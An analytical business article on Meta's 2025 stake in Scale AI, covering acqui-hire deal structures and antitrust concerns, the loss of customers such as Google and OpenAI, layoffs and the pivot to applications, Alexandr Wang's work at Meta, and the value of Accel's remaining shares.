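Three deals in 2024 had a similar structure. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a license from Character.AI and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In each case the start-up formally continued to exist, and its investors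 got at least some money.

Scale's deal was several times larger than any of these, and Meta bought equity where the others had bought licenses. Scale also kept its main business and most of its staff, and Jason Droege became its chief executive. The deal seems to fall somewhere between Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and its raid on Inflection, although Scale told its investors that it was more like the OpenAI investment, according to Newcomer. Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI the means to grow, while most of Meta's money passed through Scale to its shareholders, leaving Scale with a guaranteed customer but little new capital.

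Critics object that such deals can have the effects of a takeover without the scrutiny. Fortune (2025) points out that regulators find them harder to block because they are not structured as acquisitions. American law also makes companies notify regulators before a large purchase of voting shares and then wait, usually for 30 days. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt, which may explain how Scale could pay out Meta's money on the day it announced the deal. Meta had particular reason to avoid a review, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was then in court trying to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as *Meta Befriends Scale AI* notes.

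The worry about competition was more specific here than in the earlier deals because Scale worked for Meta's rivals. Meta could in principle learn what its rivals were training their models to do, or make it harder for them to buy data. Ryan Kolln, who runs Scale's competitor Appen, told Goldman and Garfinkle that he doubted Meta was trying to starve its rivals of data, because developers benefit from having several suppliers with different specialties. Appen stood to gain if Scale's customers feared Meta's influence, so his doubt carries some weight. It also fits the terms, since a non-voting owner has no formal power to order Scale to turn customers away, but the risk of Meta learning about its rivals' training is harder to dismiss.

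There is a decent case for these deals, though it doesn't address their effects on people outside them, whom competition law mainly exists to protect. Founders and researchers are free to change jobs, and a large company can hire them without paying anyone else. A deal that also pays investors and employees leaves them better off than a plain resignation would, and it makes people more willing to fund or join the next start-up. The case is stronger for Scale than for most, because every vested shareholder received cash, including Lucy Guo, who had left in 2018 and got $750 million.

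Regulators have examined such arrangements but done little to stop them. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, then cleared it. The FTC also asked questions about the Inflection and Adept deals. It can still sue over Scale, because American law lets it challenge a purchase of shares years later. But a judge ruled for Meta in the FTC's Instagram and WhatsApp case in November 2025, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. Nothing in Meta's accounts for March 2026 suggests that anyone had forced it to give up its stake in Scale.

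### Accel after the payout

Accel has not published what it received. Scale's tax form and statements from RIT and Toloka.vc show that the dividend was paid to shareholders, so Accel almost certainly got its cash, but the amount still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed source and on estimates of Accel's share. Accel raised $5 billion in 2026. Returning $2.5 billion from one company must have helped it do so, as must Accel's other investments and the general enthusiasm for AI.

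Accel's profile of Levine is undated, so it is unclear whether he is still a director of Scale. The board has appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive from August 10, 2026, according to a Reuters item on Stock Analysis.

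## What happened to Scale, its customers and Meta after the deal

A developer that orders training data has to show its supplier what it is working on. An order for several thousand tax problems suggests that the developer wants a model that can do accounts. The instructions to freelancers describe how the model should behave, and the grading guide, which a rival could copy, defines a good answer. Customers also hand over unreleased model outputs, safety data and roadmaps, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*.

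When Meta took 49% of Scale in June 2025, Meta's rivals had to consider what it might learn about them. Meta's shares carry no vote, and Scale said it would remain independent. But Fortune (2025) reported that Wang stayed on Scale's board while leading Meta's AI work, and by December 2026 he was Scale's chairman. Directors can normally see a company's records. A board can keep customers' work from a director with a conflict of interest, but customers have no easy way to check that it does.

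Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said of Meta in July 2025, "There's no preferential access that they have", as quoted by Mathew (2025) in *Scale AI CEO stresses startup’s independence after Meta deal*. No public evidence contradicts him. But even customers who believed him had reason to doubt that Scale could keep their data secret. In June, it left private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit, as Jackson (2025) reports in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

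### Google and OpenAI pull back

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. These figures come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which Ada Derana carried as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Five sources said Google planned to cut ties, and some said it had spent the week of the deal talking to Scale's competitors. Google wanted to leave all its key contracts with Scale, and two sources thought it could do so quickly because of how such contracts work. Microsoft was also backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking for a way out. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond.

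OpenAI gave a less consistent account. Right after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference in Paris that it would remain a customer, saying it did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over acquisitions. About a week later, a spokesperson confirmed to Metz that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). The spokesperson said Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had started winding down its reliance on Scale before Meta invested.

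### Why Scale lost the work

OpenAI said it had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, as it moved to agents and reasoning models. The timing has some independent support, since Forbes had already reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, and Reuters' sources also said the decision was several months old. If the decision was that old, Friar's remark is a little odd. She may have been polite or expected OpenAI to keep buying a little from Scale.

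Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, according to three of Reuters' sources. Yet it had planned to spend a third more on Scale in 2025 than in 2024, and it moved to leave entirely only in the week of the deal. Scale's loss of neutrality is by far the best explanation for that change. Google's earlier search for specialists probably explains why it had other suppliers to turn to. The deal may have merely sped up OpenAI's departure.

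Droege offered a third explanation on July 16, 2025, when Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and dropped 500 contractors. In a memo quoted by OODA Loop, he told employees that Scale had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly, creating "too many layers" and "excessive bureaucracy". He cut the number of generative AI teams from 16 to five. He also blamed "shifts in market demand", which could include the loss of Scale's largest customer.

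Overexpansion may explain much of Scale's disappointing revenue, though not why Google left within days of the deal. Scale was expected to take in $2 billion in 2025, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, but it took in just under $1 billion. If Google had spread its $200 million evenly over the year and stopped in mid-June, Scale would have lost about $110 million. Other customers would then account for the remaining shortfall of roughly $900 million, which is more than Scale's entire revenue in 2024. The $2 billion was probably out of reach before Meta invested, and a company that had hired for that much revenue would have had too many people even if Google had stayed.

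### Where the work went

Scale's competitors quickly announced gains. Garrett Lord of Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates and other experts, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". Jonathan Siddharth of Turing called neutrality "essential" for leading labs. Brendan Foody of Mercor, which began by using AI to recruit tech workers and now finds experts to help train models, reported a large influx of Scale's former customers. Metz's source confirmed that OpenAI had come to rely more on suppliers such as Mercor.

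These claims are sales pitches as well as evidence. Manu Sharma of Labelbox said his company would probably gain "hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of 2025 from customers leaving Scale. That is hard to reconcile with Google's budget, which had only about $110 million left for that year by the estimate above. Labelbox also had to compete for that money with Handshake, Turing, Mercor and others. Sharma may have meant an annual rate, or contracts that would pay out over several years.

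The suppliers that gained also took on some of Scale's old dependence on a few very large customers. According to a headline in The Information, documents show that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. A supplier in that position can lose a large part of its revenue in a week, as Scale did, and neutrality doesn't protect it from a customer that decides to do the work itself. Foody said many labs wanted to hire their own labelers to keep their data secure. That would help Mercor in one way, because it also builds technology for finding and vetting candidates.

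The change also affected Scale's freelancers. Five current and former contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid preparation for new projects and less work, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Contractors were increasingly leaving the platform. This makes it harder for Scale to win customers back, because a developer that needs 50 cardiologists will go to whichever company can find them.

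### From training data to applications

Droege told Forbes in May 2026, "We definitely anticipated turbulence." His first priority had been to shift investment from data labeling towards applications, meaning AI software that Scale builds for one organization's use. Customers include Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco. In October 2026, Scale agreed to build a system for Qatar University that answers students' questions and alerts advisers to those who may need help, according to a news item on Simplify's *Scale AI* page.

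Selling applications suits Scale's new position because most of the buyers do not compete with Meta. An accounting firm has much less to fear than Google does from a supplier that Meta partly owns. Newcomer reports that Meta argued at the time of the deal that its own sales team could more than replace lost business by selling Scale's labeling services to other companies.

In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege said that applications brought in $200 million to $300 million, that the data business was "very, very large", and that Scale had grown every month since the deal. He was speaking in September, only about three months after the deal, and growth is easier from the lower base that follows the loss of a company's largest customer.

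Scale's revenue for the whole of 2025 was still its highest ever, up nearly 15% on 2024. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) gives the company's annual run rate, the revenue it would bring in over a year at its current pace, as $1 billion. That is a decent result for a company many people had written off, but it is well below Sacra's estimate of $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2024. The two measures differ and Sacra's figure is an outsider's estimate, but if both are roughly right, Scale's business shrank by about a third in a year when its reported revenue grew.

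Scale's government work has had mixed results. In September 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale a contract worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the limit to $500 million. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). But Scale lost intelligence work to the start-up Enabled Intelligence, and a court upheld the start-up's $708 million award in July 2026, according to Simplify.

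The choice of Francis deSouza to replace Droege in August 2026 fits Scale's change of business. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and earlier ran the genomics company Illumina. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes his background as enterprise sales, with no model research. When Scale announced the appointment on July 30, it said that applications would overtake data within 18 months. DeSouza told Axios (*Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*) that he expected the need for data labeling to keep growing too.

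The forecast could also come true if the data business shrinks. On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale was laying off people on its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and test their models. A person familiar with the cuts put the number at dozens (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Scale confirmed the restructuring and said it was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business". It had about 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026, down from roughly 1,400 before the 2025 layoffs.

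### Have Google and OpenAI come back?

Faisal describes the frontier data team as working for labs "including OpenAI and Google". This is weak evidence that either lab is a current customer, because the phrase may come from older descriptions of Scale and neither company has confirmed it. Five days earlier, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) listed Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department as customers and mentioned neither lab. Faisal also writes that several of Meta's competitors "paused" their business with Scale, so some of them could have returned.

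Scale's revenue gives a rough limit on how much OpenAI and Google could be buying. Scale is aiming for a little over $1 billion in 2026. Meta must buy at least $500 million a year, and applications probably bring in at least $300 million, the top of Droege's range for 2025. That leaves about $200 million from all other data buyers combined, including carmakers and governments. Google alone had planned to spend that much with Scale in 2025. OpenAI or Google may well place small orders, but it is very unlikely that both have returned as large customers, especially as Scale is cutting the team that would serve them.

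### What Meta got from Wang

Zuckerberg wanted Wang to rebuild Meta's AI research after the disappointing Llama 4. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) covers a podcast on which the two men described how this began. Two days after Zuckerberg first called him for advice, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place, arguing that Meta needed a few exceptionally good people. Zuckerberg was prepared to start from scratch and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

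The lab's personal agent, Muse, came out in the United States on September 8, 2026. It quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, with 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. On October 12 Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class.

Sixteen months after hiring Wang, Meta had a popular product and a respectable model, Muse Wonder, but independent testing put the model well behind the leaders. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which that score does not cover, so the gap between the two companies' best models may be smaller.

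It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Wang. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, and its stake in Scale cost about a tenth of the 2026 figure. According to Jackson, Meta also reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival labs, so the recruiting that Zuckerberg wanted Wang to do relied partly on money. Almost any competent research chief with that budget would have produced something much better than Llama 4 by late 2026, when the whole field had advanced.

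But Wang also influenced the budget. Zuckerberg recalled asking him, during discussions in late 2025 about spending $100 billion or $200 billion, whether he was sure it would work. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". If Zuckerberg spent more because he trusted Wang, then Wang is partly responsible for both what the money bought and the risk. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Wang helped Meta start over quickly and recruit. Nothing public shows that he got more out of Meta's money than another capable leader would have.

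Meta also did a lot of data work itself. By June 2026 it had drafted engineers into Applied AI, a unit of 6,500 people, where some of them labeled data. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that staff called the unit "the gulag", that one employee hijacked a company livestream to insult an executive, and that Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". Zuckerberg admitted that month that Meta had made mistakes (IBTimes UK, *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*, 2026).

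This is strange because Meta owned nearly half of Scale and had promised to keep buying data from it. It also seems to conflict with Wang's advice that a few very good people are enough, though it isn't clear how much say he had in the decision. One likely reason is that training an agent to write software takes people who can write software, and Meta already employed thousands of them. They could also work with internal code that Meta would not want to show to freelancers. Scale evidently did not meet all of Meta's needs, and Meta may buy less from it once the five-year commitment ends.

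### The shares Accel kept

The value of Accel's remaining shares, about 9.4% of Scale by the earlier estimate, now depends on a business that is slower than the one Meta valued and different from it. Meta's $29 billion valuation was still the latest confirmed figure in December 2026, according to Sina Finance. Business Insider reported in 2025 that investors had significantly lowered their valuations of Scale, and those lower valuations are probably a better guide to what someone would pay for the shares.

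At Meta's price, Accel's shares would be worth about $2.75 billion. At ten times revenue, Scale would be worth about $10 billion and Accel's shares about $940 million. Accel paid roughly that multiple in 2024, based on Wang's revenue forecast for that year, but Wang was then forecasting that revenue would triple. Revenue grew by less than 15% in 2025, so even ten times revenue may be too high. At five times revenue, Accel's shares would be worth about $470 million.

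An investor at a firm that backed Scale later than Accel told Newcomer in June 2025 that there was "not a future of Scale as Scale" and that the deal was essentially an exit. The prediction now looks too gloomy, because Scale is still growing. Calling the deal an exit looks about right for Accel, which probably received far more in cash than its remaining shares are worth.

The timing of a sale could matter to Accel as much as the price. If Meta does have first claim on its full $14.3 billion in any sale before the end of 2027, a $10 billion sale in that period would leave Accel with nothing. Accel therefore has good reason to prefer a later sale or a stock market listing, which Scale's investors were already predicting in 2024. Scale's next finance chief, Paul Vogel, who starts on January 11, 2027, held the same job at Spotify, a listed company. His experience would help with a listing,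 but it would also be useful to Scale without one.
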